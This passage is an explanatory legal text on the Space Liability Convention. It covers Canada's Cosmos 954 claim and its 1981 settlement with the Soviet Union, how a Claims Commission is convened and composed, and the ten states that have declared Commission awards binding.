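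A lawsuit is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Kerrest feared that the space industry would create "one-satellite companies", just as shipowners have often put each vessel in a separate company. A treaty claim is made against a state, and a state that can launch rockets is more likely to be able to pay. The treaty is also the better route when a government carried out the launch and its own law gives it immunity. The treaty offers less of an advantage for a collision in orbit, where it too requires fault.

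The table compares the two routes for damage on the ground.

| | Treaty claim | Lawsuit in the launching State | Usually better for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Her government prepares the claim; the two states normally share a Claims Commission's expenses equally | She usually has to pay for lawyers and evidence | Treaty |
| Control | Her government decides whether to claim and when to settle | She decides | Lawsuit |
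| Standard of liability | Absolute, with no ceiling and few defences | Depends on national law, which may require fault or set a ceiling | Treaty |
| Enforceability of the result | Binding only if both states have agreed, and no court can force a state to pay | A binding judgment that courts can enforce | Lawsuit |
| Ability to pay | A state, which is normally solvent | Often a company, which may not be able to pay for a major accident | Treaty |
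| Who receives the money | Her government | The victim | Lawsuit |

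## Cosmos 954: how the only formal claim was filed and settled

Canada and the Soviet Union were both parties to the Convention. Canada filed a diplomatic claim over the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 and settled it through negotiations for 3 million Canadian dollars. These were the first two steps of the Convention's procedure.

### A falling reactor and unanswered questions

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954 on 18 September 1977 to track ships by radar. The radar needed a lot of power, so the satellite carried a small reactor with about 45 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to Dean and Lackenbauer's *Operation Morning Light* (2018). At the end of the mission, a rocket motor should have lifted the reactor into a higher orbit, where it could have stayed for at least 250 years. Pietkiewicz writes in *The "Liability Convention" in a Clash with Practice* (2023) that the precise causes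 of the failure are still unknown. Because liability was absolute, the uncertainty did not weaken Canada's claim.

American trackers had watched the satellite's orbit decay since November, and the United States warned Canada on 19 January 1978. The Soviet government gave Canada no warning because it expected any debris to fall near the Aleutian Islands. On the morning of 24 January, the satellite re-entered the atmosphere over the Pacific coast and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories and parts of Alberta and Saskatchewan. Health Canada's *COSMOS 954* puts the affected area at 124,000 square kilometres.

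The same day, a Canadian official gave the Soviet ambassador a list of urgent questions, which Farand (1980) reproduces in *L'apport du Canada en matière de responsabilité internationale*. Canada asked whether the power source was a reactor, how much fuel it held, what shielding it had and where the debris might land. It also asked what kind of search the Soviet Union would have carried out on its own territory. The ambassador replied that the reactor should have burned up completely and that any pollution would be insignificant. He offered to send a team of specialists, but Canada had already accepted American help and wanted answers first.

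The Japanese space agency JAXA's copy of *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981) includes Canada's full statement of claim. In it, Canada complained that it had repeated its questions several times, most recently on 13 April, without getting timely and complete answers. Pietkiewicz dates the first official Soviet reply to 20 February, and it only expressed regret that the search had gone ahead without Soviet specialists. The Soviet Union sent some technical information on 21 March and more on 31 May. Canada acknowledged that the May note had helped it decide what to do, but the first and much larger phase of the search had ended nearly six weeks earlier.

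Canada still proved whose satellite it was despite the delay. The Soviet Union had notified the UN of the launch, and it admitted in the May note that debris found in the Northwest Territories came from Cosmos 954. One fragment also had Cyrillic lettering.

### What Canada counted

Canadian and American crews flew over the area with radiation detectors, and helicopter teams then picked up what the crews had found. They recovered about 66 kilograms of wreckage, some of it lethally radioactive. According to Health Canada's page, only about 0.1 per cent of the power source was recovered.

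Farand reported no harm to anyone's health. But an official quoted by Dean and Lackenbauer said about 10,000 people lived in the area where debris might have fallen. Many worried about their drinking water, fish and caribou, and the authorities restricted travel north of the town of Snowdrift for about a month. Canada claimed only the costs of its own departments and agencies, and nothing on behalf of these residents.

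The statement of claim gives these figures, in Canadian dollars:

| Period (1978) | Total cost | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I, 24 January to 20 April | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II, 21 April to 15 October | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Both | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

Canada claimed only the costs it would not have had without the satellite. Lee and Sproule, two officials of its foreign ministry, attributed this to a strict interpretation of Article XII of the Convention in *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* (1989). Payment under that article should restore the claimant's earlier position, and Canada would have paid its soldiers' wages anyway. An NZPA press report, *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979), got the total wrong but listed travel, overtime and equipment rental among the likely items. Farand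 adds that Canada did include the costs of taking people away from their normal jobs.

Canada could have asked for more. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, thought it would have been justified in claiming interest on its losses, but it claimed none. Canada also left out the cost of the American help, an estimated 3 million dollars. The United States had not made repayment a condition of that help.

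The settlement of 3 million covered about 50 per cent of Canada's claim and 21 per cent of its total costs. The Soviet negotiators were less tough than the second figure suggests. Canada never recovered almost 11 million of its costs, but it had left 7.9 million of that out of its claim before the talks began. A Claims Commission would hardly have awarded costs that Canada had not claimed.

### Whether the clean-up counted as damage

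The weakest part of Canada's case was its claim to have suffered damage as the Convention defines it. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was damage to property. It measured the loss by the cost of the search and clean-up, which it said had restored the land as far as possible. It also argued that international law required it to limit the harm, and that it could not have done so without searching.

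The lawyer Peter Haanappel disputed this in 1978, writing that there seemed to be no measurable damage to the Canadian environment. He argued that the treaty's definition could not cover the cost of preventing damage that had never occurred. Schwartz and Berlin replied that contamination had immediately reduced the value of the land, and that tribunals award damages even when a loss is hard to measure. This is a good answer for places where searchers found debris, but a weaker one for the cost of flying over land that turned out to be clean.

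Farand argued that the clean land had been damaged too, because nobody could use any of the area normally until someone had checked that it was safe. He regarded the fear of damage as damage in itself. But he conceded that a claimant could not be sure of recovering the cost of such checks under the Convention. During the drafting, the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain opposed covering indirect damage, while Japan and Italy supported it. The final text neither includes nor excludes indirect damage. The Soviet Union therefore had a respectable defence, even though it could not deny that the satellite was its own.

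Canada also relied on general international law. It argued that the satellite had violated Canada's sovereignty just by entering its airspace, and that absolute liability for dangerous space activities had become a general principle binding on all states. Schwartz and Berlin considered the first argument extremely weak because they found practically no support for compensating an accidental intrusion that does no material harm. They also thought the Soviet Union could argue that the Convention ruled out any wider claim. Farand noticed that Canada had mentioned the violation of its sovereignty without developing the point, and suspected that it wanted to exhaust its arguments under the Convention first.

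### January or March?

Canada told the Soviet Union in early March 1978 that it intended to file a claim. It presented the claim on 23 January 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash and just within the Convention's one-year limit. Farand explains that the government waited so it could calculate its costs as precisely as possible.

The claim was still incomplete. The January papers included the statement of claim, the diplomatic correspondence and a breakdown of the Phase I costs. On 15 March 1979, Canada submitted the breakdown for Phase II and a list of the recovered debris. It also corrected the Phase II costs, which reduced the claim by about 15,000 dollars, to 6,026,083.56 dollars.

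The two deliveries probably explain why accounts of the case give different dates. Schwartz and Berlin date the formal claim to 23 March 1979, but this looks like a slip, since their footnote gives 23 January for the statement of claim. An editors' note in *Canada* (1979), a reprint of the documents in the journal *International Legal Materials*, confirms that the first note came on 23 January and the second on 15 March.

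The date matters because the year for negotiations starts once the documents have been submitted. Farand, who worked in the legal office of Canada's foreign ministry, counted from 15 March 1979. That was also the safer date for Canada, because the Soviet Union could have argued that the January papers were incomplete. By that count, either government could have asked for a Claims Commission from mid-March 1980.

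| Date | Event | Position under the Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 24 January 1978 | The satellite breaks up over Canada | Canada has a year to present a claim |
| 23 January 1979 | Canada presents its claim | One day remains |
| 15 March 1979 | Canada delivers the last documents | The year for negotiations starts |
| February 1980 | First round of talks | About a month of that year remains |
| Mid-March 1980 | The year for negotiations ends | Either side may ask for a Commission |
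| June and November 1980 | Second and third rounds | The governments keep negotiating |
| 2 April 1981 | They sign a settlement | A Commission is no longer needed |

### From silence to a settlement

The Soviet Union let most of the year for negotiations pass without a substantial response. The Canadian foreign ministry told Christol (1980, *International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*) that it had received none by September 1979. On 28 September, the Soviet representative at the UN told his Canadian counterpart that one could be expected, but it had still not arrived on 31 October.

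Schwartz and Berlin place the three rounds of talks in February, June and November 1980. The first took place shortly before Canada gained the right to ask for a Commission, which suggests that the deadline had some effect. In 1980, Farand expected the Soviet Union's dislike of third-party settlement to speed up an agreement. But the timing could be a coincidence, and the deadline did not produce a quick deal, since Canada negotiated for more than a year after it could have asked for a Commission.

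In its January 1979 statement of claim, Canada had reserved the right to recover all the costs it would incur if the case went to a Commission. It had also reserved the right to interest on whatever the Commission awarded, but only from the date of the award, so even if it had won in full, it would have received no interest for the years it had already waited.

Canada's ambassador and a Soviet deputy foreign minister signed the settlement, a short formal agreement called a protocol, in Moscow on 2 April 1981. The text published by the Government of Canada (1981) has three articles. The Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite, Canada agreed to accept it, and the agreement took effect on signature. The protocol does not mention the Liability Convention or acknowledge that the Soviet Union was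 liable.

Canada gave up more than half of its claim. In 1979, it had reserved the right to claim again for damage it had not yet identified or that might occur later. By settling "all matters", it gave up that right too, although searchers had recovered hardly any of the reactor's fuel. If someone in the north had later fallen ill from a missed fragment, the Soviet Union could have argued that it had already paid.

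### Why Canada accepted half

One reading of the case is that the treaty worked. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paid Canada, a NATO member, for an accident involving a secret military programme, even though it could plausibly argue that the treaty did not cover the loss. The process took three years and two months, and Canada never had to prove fault. Schwartz and Berlin called the payment an important precedent.

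The Convention contributed to the outcome by giving Canada a deadline for filing, a basis for the claim and a way to calculate the amount. Pietkiewicz goes too far in arguing that the settlement shows the Convention has never been used, since Canada relied on it at every stage up to the talks. His argument is stronger for the settlement itself, because two governments could have signed the same protocol without a liability treaty.

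The Soviet Union also had reasons to pay that did not depend on the Convention. Cosmos 954 was its twentieth satellite with a nuclear power source, and the accident had led Canada to campaign at the UN for new rules on such satellites. The Soviet Union at first opposed a working group, but governments agreed to create one in the summer of 1978. The Soviet Union may have wanted to keep flying reactors and seen 3 million dollars as a cheap way to show that it would pay for accidents.

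The Soviet Union may also have felt pressure from the American example. By July 1979, Canada had been waiting almost six months for a reply from Moscow. That month, as the space station Skylab was about to fall, NASA's general counsel said publicly that the United States would pay for any damage. Skylab's debris landed in Australia without any reported harm, and Australia never filed a claim.

A less favourable reading is that Canada accepted half of what it had claimed because the next step, a Claims Commission, might have produced only a recommendation. Canada might have spent another year and a half on the case, won, and still not been paid.

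The risk that the Soviet Union would not pay a non-binding award could have lowered the settlement. Suppose, using invented odds, that Canada saw a 70 per cent chance of winning its full 6.03 million before a Commission, and a 70 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would then pay. The expected payment would have been about 2.95 million, slightly less than the 3 million Canada accepted. If payment after a win had been certain, the expected payment would have been about 4.2 million, and Canada would have had good reason to hold out for more. The example ignores legal costs, delay and the chance of a partial award. Doubts about whether the clean-up counted as damage could have produced the same discount, even if every award had been binding.

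The threat of a Commission may also have helped Canada. A published award would have embarrassed the Soviet Union even if it was only a recommendation, and Farand thought Soviet reluctance to face a third party would work in Canada's favour. If he was right, Canada might have got less than half without that threat.

Eight years after the settlement, Lee and Sproule gave the Canadian officials' own explanation in a footnote. They wrote that treating the 50 per cent payment as proof that compensation under the Convention is inadequate was an oversimplification. The settlement, they wrote, reflected past lump-sum settlements, political considerations and "the desirability of prolonging negotiations". "Desirability" is probably a misprint for "undesirability", since a wish to keep talking would not explain why Canada accepted less.

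The comparison with past lump sums is fair, since governments have often settled for much less than half. But Lee and Sproule worked for the ministry that had negotiated the deal, and had an interest in defending it. They also do not list the non-binding award or the doubts about damage, the two explanations that matter most for judging the Convention. Either could be part of what they meant by political considerations or by not wanting to prolong the talks.

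The published correspondence ends in March 1979, before the two sides had discussed any figures. Schwartz and Berlin's summary of the talks gives the months of the three rounds but not the offers, so it is unclear whether the Soviet Union started at zero or close to 3 million. It is also unclear whether Canada ever threatened to ask for a Commission, or whether the Soviet negotiators disputed the damage, the amount or both. The protocol does not answer these questions, because it gives a single round sum for "all matters" and does not show which of Canada's arguments the Soviet Union had accepted. Records of the 1980 meetings from either foreign ministry could answer them.

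## Convening the Claims Commission, and why no one has

Under Article XIV of the Liability Convention, if a year of talks brings no settlement, the two states "shall establish" a Claims Commission at the request of either one. From mid-March 1980, Canada could have demanded a Commission over Cosmos 954 without Soviet agreement, but it kept negotiating.

### The calendar

The Convention sets no deadline for requesting a Commission after the year of talks, so a government can go on negotiating for as long as it likes. The launching State may also request one, for example if it thinks the claim is inflated and wants independent members to reject it.

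Each state has two months from the request to appoint its member. If the states have not agreed on a Chairman within four months of the request, either can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint one within a further two months. Once established, the Commission has a year to give its award.

The table applies these limits to the Kenyan stallholder injured by a French rocket stage on 10 March 2027. It assumes that she does not sue, that Kenya files its claim and all its documents on the last permitted day, and that everyone uses the full time allowed.

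| Step | Latest date | Months since the injury |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya presents its claim and documents | 10 March 2028 | 12 |
| The year of talks ends and Kenya requests a Commission | 10 March 2029 | 24 |
| Kenya and France each appoint a member | 10 May 2029 | 26 |
| They agree on a Chairman | 10 July 2029 | 28 |
| If they cannot agree, the Secretary-General appoints one | 10 September 2029 | 30 |
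| The Commission gives its award | 10 September 2030 | 42 |

Kenya would wait up to 18 months from its request for a commission to the award. It could save almost a year by filing its claim soon after the accident, but it could shorten the year of talks only if France agreed.

The case could also take longer than 42 months. The Commission may extend its one-year deadline for a decision if it finds this necessary. If Kenya sent some documents late, as Canada did, the year of talks would start late too. The Convention has no rule on whether that year restarts when a claimant revises its claim, so a launching State that wanted to delay could argue that it does.

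If Canada had asked for a Commission in mid-March 1980, the award would have been due by mid-September 1981, unless the Commission extended the deadline. The two governments signed their settlement only five and a half months before that date.

### Members, votes and costs

The Convention sets no qualifications for members. A government could appoint one of its own diplomats, and no rule requires the Chairman to come from a third country.

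Under Article XVIII, the Commission decides whether the claim is justified and sets the sum payable, if any. Three members decide by majority vote, so the Chairman needs at least one other member's support. If the claimant's appointee wants to award 6 million dollars, the launching State's appointee nothing and the Chairman 4 million, the claimant's appointee will probably accept 4 million. The Convention has no rule for breaking the deadlock if each member insists on a different figure.

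The Commission sets its own procedure and chooses where to sit. Under Article XX, the two sides share its expenses equally unless it decides otherwise, so it could make a launching State that had needlessly prolonged the proceedings pay more.

Several states may join on one side of a case, but under Article XVII this does not enlarge the Commission. If Kenya and India both claimed over the French rocket stage and joined their cases, they would have to appoint one member together. If they failed to do so in time, the Chairman would decide the case alone. Article XVII does not specify who decides whether states should join. If Kenya and India brought separate cases, two Commissions could reach different conclusions about the same accident.

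### How three governments stopped a commission in 1950

A launching State might try to stop the procedure by appointing nobody. Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania had done this successfully two decades before the Convention.

The peace treaties that these countries signed after the Second World War required them to respect human rights. Allied governments, including Britain and the United States, accused them of violating that duty, and they rejected the charges. Under the treaties, a commission would settle any dispute about their interpretation or execution. Each side would appoint one member, and the two would agree on a third. If they could not agree within a month, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose one. The three governments refused to appoint anyone, and the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice.

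In March 1950, the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion Concerning the Interpretation of Peace Treaties* (1950) held by eleven votes to three that the governments were obliged to appoint their members. The governments still refused. In July, the court's *Interpretation of Peace Treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania (Second Phase)* (1950) held by eleven votes to two that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member despite their refusal.

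They reasoned that his power came only from the treaties, which allowed him to help two sides that could not agree on a third member. They did not think this covered a government that refused to take part. Appointing the third member without that government's appointee would also have created a commission of two, which the treaties did not provide for. The other government's appointee could have blocked any decision by disagreeing with the neutral member, and the commission's decisions would have carried less moral authority.

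The three governments were breaking their treaties, but the judges did not think this gave the Secretary-General any extra power. Their task was "to interpret the Treaties, not to revise them". They answered the objection that many other arbitration clauses followed the same model by saying that refusals would be rare, because a state normally wants its own member on the commission. They added that the few treaties that dealt with a refusal did so expressly.

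### Why refusing to appoint would fail under the Convention

If one side does not appoint a member in time, Article XVI of the Liability Convention expressly requires the Chairman to form a single-member Commission at the other side's request.

Suppose France ignores Kenya's request completely. After two months, France has missed the deadline for appointing its member. After four months there is still no agreed Chairman, so Kenya asks the Secretary-General to appoint one. Within two more months the Chairman is in place, and Kenya asks the Chairman to sit alone. France has delayed the case no longer than the ordinary limits allow, and it has lost its say in who decides it. Kenya loses its own appointee too, because the Chairman sits alone.

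France could argue from the 1950 opinion that the Secretary-General cannot appoint a Chairman when a party refuses to cooperate at all. Article XV allows the appointment if the parties reach "no agreement" on a Chairman, and the judges held in 1950 that similar wording did not cover a complete refusal to cooperate. If the argument succeeded, there would be no Chairman and so there could be no single-member Commission.

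The argument is weak because it would limit Article XVI to the odd case of a state that helps choose the Chairman but will not name its own member. The judges were also worried about creating a body the treaties had not provided for, but the Convention does provide for a single-member Commission.

### Where the procedure could still stall

The greatest risk is that the Secretary-General does not appoint a Chairman. The Convention gives nobody else the power to do so, and the single-member Commission cannot be formed without one. A Secretary-General under pressure from a powerful launching State might hesitate or want legal advice first. In the peace treaties dispute, about nine months passed between the General Assembly's request for advice and the second advisory opinion. If the Secretary-General appointed a Chairman after the two-month limit, the launching State could argue that the appointment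 was invalid. The better reading is probably that the limit is meant to speed up the appointment, since the Convention does not provide that the power expires.

A launching State might also appoint a member who resigns halfway through the case. Under Article XVI, the parties fill a vacancy by the same procedure as the original appointment. If the launching State named no replacement, the claimant would argue that the Chairman could sit alone. But the two-month limit for appointments runs from the request for a Commission, and that request would be long past. The claimant could also argue that the remaining two members may carry on. In 1950 the judges did not dispute that arbitrators had reached valid decisions after a colleague withdrew, but they considered those cases irrelevant to a commission that had never been properly formed.

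The Commission would also have difficulty getting evidence, because the Convention gives it no express power to make a government hand over documents. It could write rules on evidence into its procedure and count a refusal to produce documents against the launching State, but it could not search government offices or rocket factories. For damage on the ground, this matters less than in an ordinary lawsuit, because the claimant does not have to prove why the object failed. Missing records could still prevent the claimant from proving whose object fell, or how much toxic fuel or radioactive material was on board. After a collision in orbit, the claimant has to prove fault, so missing records could determine the outcome.

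### One claim in more than fifty years

Pedrazzi wrote in 2008 that there had never been a Claims Commission. Isnardi found in 2020 that it had still not heard a case (*Problems with Enforcing International Space Law on Private Actors*). More recently, Perry counted only one use of the Convention, over Cosmos 954.

An award would be hard to miss, because the Commission must publish it and send a certified copy to the Secretary-General. But a request for a Commission could go unnoticed, because the two governments do not have to announce it, and they need to tell the UN only if they want the Secretary-General to appoint the Chairman. Claims that governments settle quietly could also go unnoticed.

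We can infer little about how well the procedure would work from more than fifty years without a Commission. Only one claim is known, so at most one Commission could have been convened. If nine in ten claims between governments were settled through talks, even a good procedure would have had a 90 per cent chance of going unused. The non-binding award and the exclusion of private parties may be major shortcomings, as Isnardi considers them, but the lack of cases is weak evidence for that.

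However, the weaknesses of the Commission, the final step in the claims process, may be part of the reason governments have made so few claims. An explanation therefore has to cover both the missing claims and Canada's decision not to ask for a Commission.

### Little damage and small payments

The simplest explanation is that falling debris has rarely hurt anyone. Unless another country's debris kills or badly injures someone, a government has little reason to begin a procedure that could last three and a half years.

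The financial losses have been small too. Uluç (2023), in *Binding Arbitration of Disputes Arising from Space Accidents*, thought that outdated space law had attracted little attention mainly because no accident had led to a major international dispute over severe economic damage. Small claims are unattractive because the parties share the Commission's costs equally. In a hypothetical case where the Commission costs 600,000 dollars, the claimant pays 300,000. If the claimant has a 70 per cent chance of winning and the launching State is certain to pay any award, the claim must be worth about 430,000 dollars just for the expected award to cover that share. A claim for minor property damage would not be worth bringing unless the claimant could count on the Commission to make the other side pay the costs.

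A company may also settle the matter itself. The Orange County Bar Association's *Who Pays When You Get Hit by Space Debris* (2025) gives the example of Canadian farmers whose land was hit by parts of SpaceX's Starlink satellites. According to the article, SpaceX collected the pieces because it wanted to recover its intellectual property, and it voluntarily paid the farmers a nominal sum for their inconvenience. Such a payment may be enough for a farmer with scrap in a field, but it is less likely to satisfy the family of someone who has been killed.

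Recent falls of space debris fit these explanations but do not test them well. Taylor Wessing's *From orbit to courtroom* lists debris on farmland in Saskatchewan in August 2024, a rocket ring in Kenya in December 2024 and SpaceX debris in Poland in February 2025. No government is known to have asked for a Commission over these falls, but it may be too early to expect a request. If Poland knew at once whose debris it was and used the full year to file, it could not ask for a Commission before February 2027. Kenya took months to identify the ring, so its filing deadline fell after December 2025, and it too might not be able to ask for a Commission until 2027. Canada could have asked by August 2026, but only if it had filed a claim.

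### Politics, bargaining and the value of an award

Even a government with a strong case may prefer not to claim. *This Is What Legally Happens If An Uncontrolled Rocket Damages Something* (Paoletta, 2021) quotes the space lawyer Michael Listner, who regarded invoking the Convention as a political decision rather than a legal one. He thought a government could have a large smoking crater on its territory and still do nothing. Asking for a Commission is a more public step than sending a diplomatic note, so a government willing to claim by note might still not ask for a Commission.

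The one known claim, which Canada made against the Soviet Union during the Cold War, is harder to explain by political caution. A state may even find it easier to claim against a rival than against an ally or a major lender, because it has less goodwill to lose, though one case is too few to show a pattern.

The last two explanations imply opposite things about how well the procedure works. Governments may settle because either side can force the case to a Commission. The Commission would then be useful even though no one has convened it, much as many lawsuits end before trial because both sides can guess what the judge would do. Or claimants may settle for less because they don't think an award that normally only recommends payment is worth another year and a half of work. Perry and Isnardi point out that a hostile launching State could ignore such an award.

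Cosmos 954 fits either account. The 18-month wait alone does not explain Canada's choice very well, since the talks took more than another year. But Canada could not have known in March 1980 how long the talks would last, and at any later point a Commission would still have meant a wait of up to 18 months.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Better evidence could show how much each one matters:

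| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Few serious injuries | Governments start to claim once debris kills or badly injures people abroad |
| Small losses | Governments claim for expensive damage but drop cheap cases, and their files mention the cost |
| Private or voluntary payment | Victims have received sums close to their losses and signed away further claims |
| Political caution | After similar damage, governments claim less often against states they depend on, and officials cite the relationship |
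| Settlement under threat of a Commission | Claimants mention Article XIV in the talks, and offers rise as the year runs out |
| Award not worth the wait | Claimants accept low offers because they doubt they would be paid, and states that have agreed to binding awards use the Commission more |

On present evidence, the Claims Commission has probably gone unused mostly because there has been little serious damage. States have therefore made almost no claims, and a Commission cannot be convened without one. But Canada did claim 6 million dollars, and the lack of serious damage cannot explain why it did not ask for a Commission.

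The lack of past awards may also discourage governments from convening a Commission, since they cannot easily predict what it would decide, and this makes it riskier to go first. A Commission in the Cosmos 954 case could have ruled on whether clean-up costs count as damage. Instead, the UN General Assembly addressed the point in its 1992 principles on nuclear power in space. According to Pedrazzi, these provide that compensation under the Convention includes properly documented costs of search, recovery and clean-up, as well as the cost of help from other countries. He considers the principles very important for interpreting the Convention, although they are not formally binding.

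## When an award binds and when it only recommends

Under Article XIX of the Liability Convention, a Claims Commission's decision is binding only "if the parties have so agreed". Otherwise the Commission gives a "final and recommendatory award", which the two governments must consider in good faith but need not carry out. If Canada had taken its claim over Cosmos 954 to a Commission, it could have won only a recommendation, because the Soviet Union, unlike Canada, had not agreed in advance to treat awards as binding.

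### What good faith requires

The Commission judges a claim by the same standards whether or not its award is binding, and it must give reasons. A launching State that refuses to pay is therefore rejecting a reasoned finding about what it owes, which is harder to dismiss than a mediator's suggested compromise. The award is "final" in that the Convention provides no appeal and no further step if the launching State does not pay.

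The Convention does not define good faith. Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge of the International Court of Justice, considered a similar duty in a 1955 opinion on UN General Assembly recommendations about South West Africa, now Namibia. He wrote that a state did not have to follow a recommendation, but had to give it due consideration in good faith and explain any decision not to follow it. He added that a state that kept disregarding recommendations might eventually be acting illegally. In 2014, the court said that Japan should have given due regard to non-binding recommendations on whaling, and it counted against Japan the lack of evidence that it had studied the alternatives. Both cases concerned states with a continuing duty to cooperate with an international body, so they are only a rough guide to a single award of money.

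Suppose a Commission recommends that France pay Kenya 200,000 euros for the stallholder injured by the French rocket stage. France would have to study the award and form an honest view of it. It would break this duty if it announced beforehand that it would ignore the award. But it could lawfully refuse to pay because it thought the Commission had misjudged her injuries. On Lauterpacht's view, France would have to give its reasons, although Article XIX does not expressly require this. The article also sets no deadline for a response, so France could spend years claiming to consider the award. Kenya would have the same duty, so if the Commission recommended no payment, Kenya would have to honestly consider dropping its claim.

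A refusal does not cancel the debt, because Article II of the Convention obliges a launching State to pay for damage on the ground whether or not the award is binding. Without a binding award, though, Kenya has no ruling that France must accept on whether it owes compensation and how much. Kenya could seek such a ruling from the International Court of Justice only if France had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the dispute, since the Liability Convention does not confer jurisdiction.

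### What each side wanted

The negotiators disagreed for years about third-party settlement, and Hailbronner recounts that by the summer of 1968 the Western and Communist states were too far apart to reach agreement. Western governments considered it essential that a neutral third party decide the claim if talks failed. The Soviet Union and Hungary rejected both an arbitration commission and the International Court of Justice. The Hungarian draft offered a committee with equal numbers from each side. The US delegate pointed out that, in the simplest case, this would mean one person from the launching State and one from the claimant State. Hailbronner thought such a committee obviously could not reach a final decision. It could if both members agreed, but in that case the two governments could probably have settled the claim themselves.

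France argued for compulsory arbitration in December 1970, in a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1970). Its delegate, Deleau, said that the treaty's essential purpose was to give victims effective and complete protection, and that compulsory arbitration matched practice in other fields of international law. France also wanted the law of the place where the damage happened to govern compensation. Deleau appeared to blame the deadlock partly on some governments' reluctance to put international law above their own.

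The Soviet refusal was part of a general policy. Foster (1973) remarked in *The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* that the Soviet bloc usually rejected compulsory adjudication with binding decisions. Soviet lawyers saw it as an intrusion on sovereignty and thought a state should consent to each case separately.

The Soviet Union had a more specific reason for caution in space law. It wanted the launching State's law to determine compensation, and both it and Hungary complained that international law was too vague to settle a lawsuit. Under the rules that states eventually adopted, a binding tribunal would have applied international law, justice and equity to claims with no ceiling. That would have been a large and unpredictable risk for a country that launched as often as the Soviet Union. The United States had similar exposure, but it had tried to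 limit it by proposing a ceiling on liability.

By the time Deleau spoke, France had already given up most of its position. It would accept arbitration that depended on both sides' consent, but it insisted on three points:

- compensation that put the victim in the position she would have been in without the damage;
- an impartial committee of three, with the UN Secretary-General naming the third member if the parties could not agree;
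- published conclusions that ended the procedure, even if they were not binding.

All three points are in the Convention.

### The Canadian amendment

The UN's legal subcommittee on outer space adopted a draft convention in June 1971. Foster writes that Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden could not support it, mainly because they doubted that its articles on compensation and dispute settlement were adequate. These objections were related, since a generous standard of compensation is worth less if the launching State can decline to apply it.

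The UN General Assembly's *International co-operation in the peaceful uses of outer space* (1971) records that on 8 November Canada proposed an addition to Article XIX. It would have let any party declare, at any time, that it would treat Commission decisions as binding towards any other state that accepted the same obligation. The governments that held the treaty's official documents would have received these declarations and sent copies to the other parties.

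Three days later the sponsors of the resolution approving the Convention, including the United States and the Soviet Union, offered a weaker alternative that left the treaty unchanged and added a paragraph to the resolution. In paragraph 3 of what became resolution 2777, the General Assembly "notes" that a state may make such a declaration "on becoming a Party". Canada then chose not to press its amendment to a vote.

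The resolution gave states no new power, because Article XIX already allows two governments to agree that an award will be binding. Its practical value was standard wording that a state could use to reach this agreement with every other state that used it, without negotiating with each one separately.

The committee approved the revised resolution by 90 votes to none, with Canada, Iran, Japan and Sweden abstaining. Several governments that voted in favour said they would have preferred all awards to be binding. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 29 November by 93 votes to none, with the same four states abstaining, according to the UN General Assembly's *1998th Plenary Meeting* (1971). The astronaut Alan Shepard, speaking for the United States, called the draft "a sound treaty" under which victims could reasonably expect prompt and fair payment.

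The compromise gave up a binding final step to keep both of the main launching powers in the treaty. Foster believed that without the compromise there would probably have been no liability convention, which is plausible given how long the Soviet bloc had held out. The other governments might have written a stricter treaty without the Soviet Union, but it would not have helped Canada in 1978. Canada would have had to rely on the single sentence in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, with no agreed claims procedure.

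### Ten declarations

Ten states have made an acceptance declaration, a statement that they will treat Claims Commission decisions as binding. The dates and wording below come from Overheid.nl.

| State | Joined the Convention | Made its declaration | Accepts binding awards towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 1977 | April 1972 | States that reciprocate |
| Ireland | June 1972 | June 1972 | States accepting the same obligation |
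| New Zealand | October 1974 | October 1974 | Any state, with no condition |
| Canada | February 1975 | February 1975 | States accepting the same obligation |
| Sweden | June 1976 | June 1976 | States accepting the same obligation |
| Denmark | April 1977 | April 1977 | States accepting the same obligation |
| Austria | January 1980 | January 1980 | States accepting the same obligation |
| Netherlands | February 1981 | February 1981 | States accepting the same obligation |
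| Norway | April 1995 | May 1995 | States accepting the same obligation |
| Finland | February 1977 | October 2001 | States accepting the same obligation |

Greece made its declaration when it signed, five years before it ratified. Finland made its declaration more than 24 years after joining, although the 1971 resolution mentions only declarations made on becoming a party. Overheid.nl records no objection to Finland's declaration. There is little basis for one, because Article XIX, which Finland cited along with the resolution, does not specify when or how the parties must agree. The United Nations registered Canada's declaration as one made in respect of Article XIX(2).

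No state has made a declaration since Finland, although 15 more states have joined the Convention. The United States, Russia, China, France, India, Japan and the United Kingdom have not made one. China and the United Kingdom attached statements to the Convention, but these concern the recognition of governments.

Nine of the ten declarations are reciprocal, meaning that the state promises to obey awards only towards states that have made the same promise. If debris from an Austrian satellite damages a Swedish farm, the award binds both governments. If the satellite is Russian, the award binds neither, because Russia has not made the promise. The two governments could still agree to a binding award for that one case. Russia might want to do so if it expected to win, because a binding dismissal would oblige Sweden to drop the claim.

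The ten states with declarations form 45 pairs. Overheid.nl lists 96 states as parties, which makes 4,560 possible pairs, so two parties picked at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of already being committed to a binding award. This figure overstates how well the system covers likely claims, since those are most likely to involve the states that launch most often. If the seven countries named above without declarations all made one, the number of pairs would rise only to 136, or 3 per cent, but those pairs would cover far more of the risk.

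### Why the launching powers have stayed out

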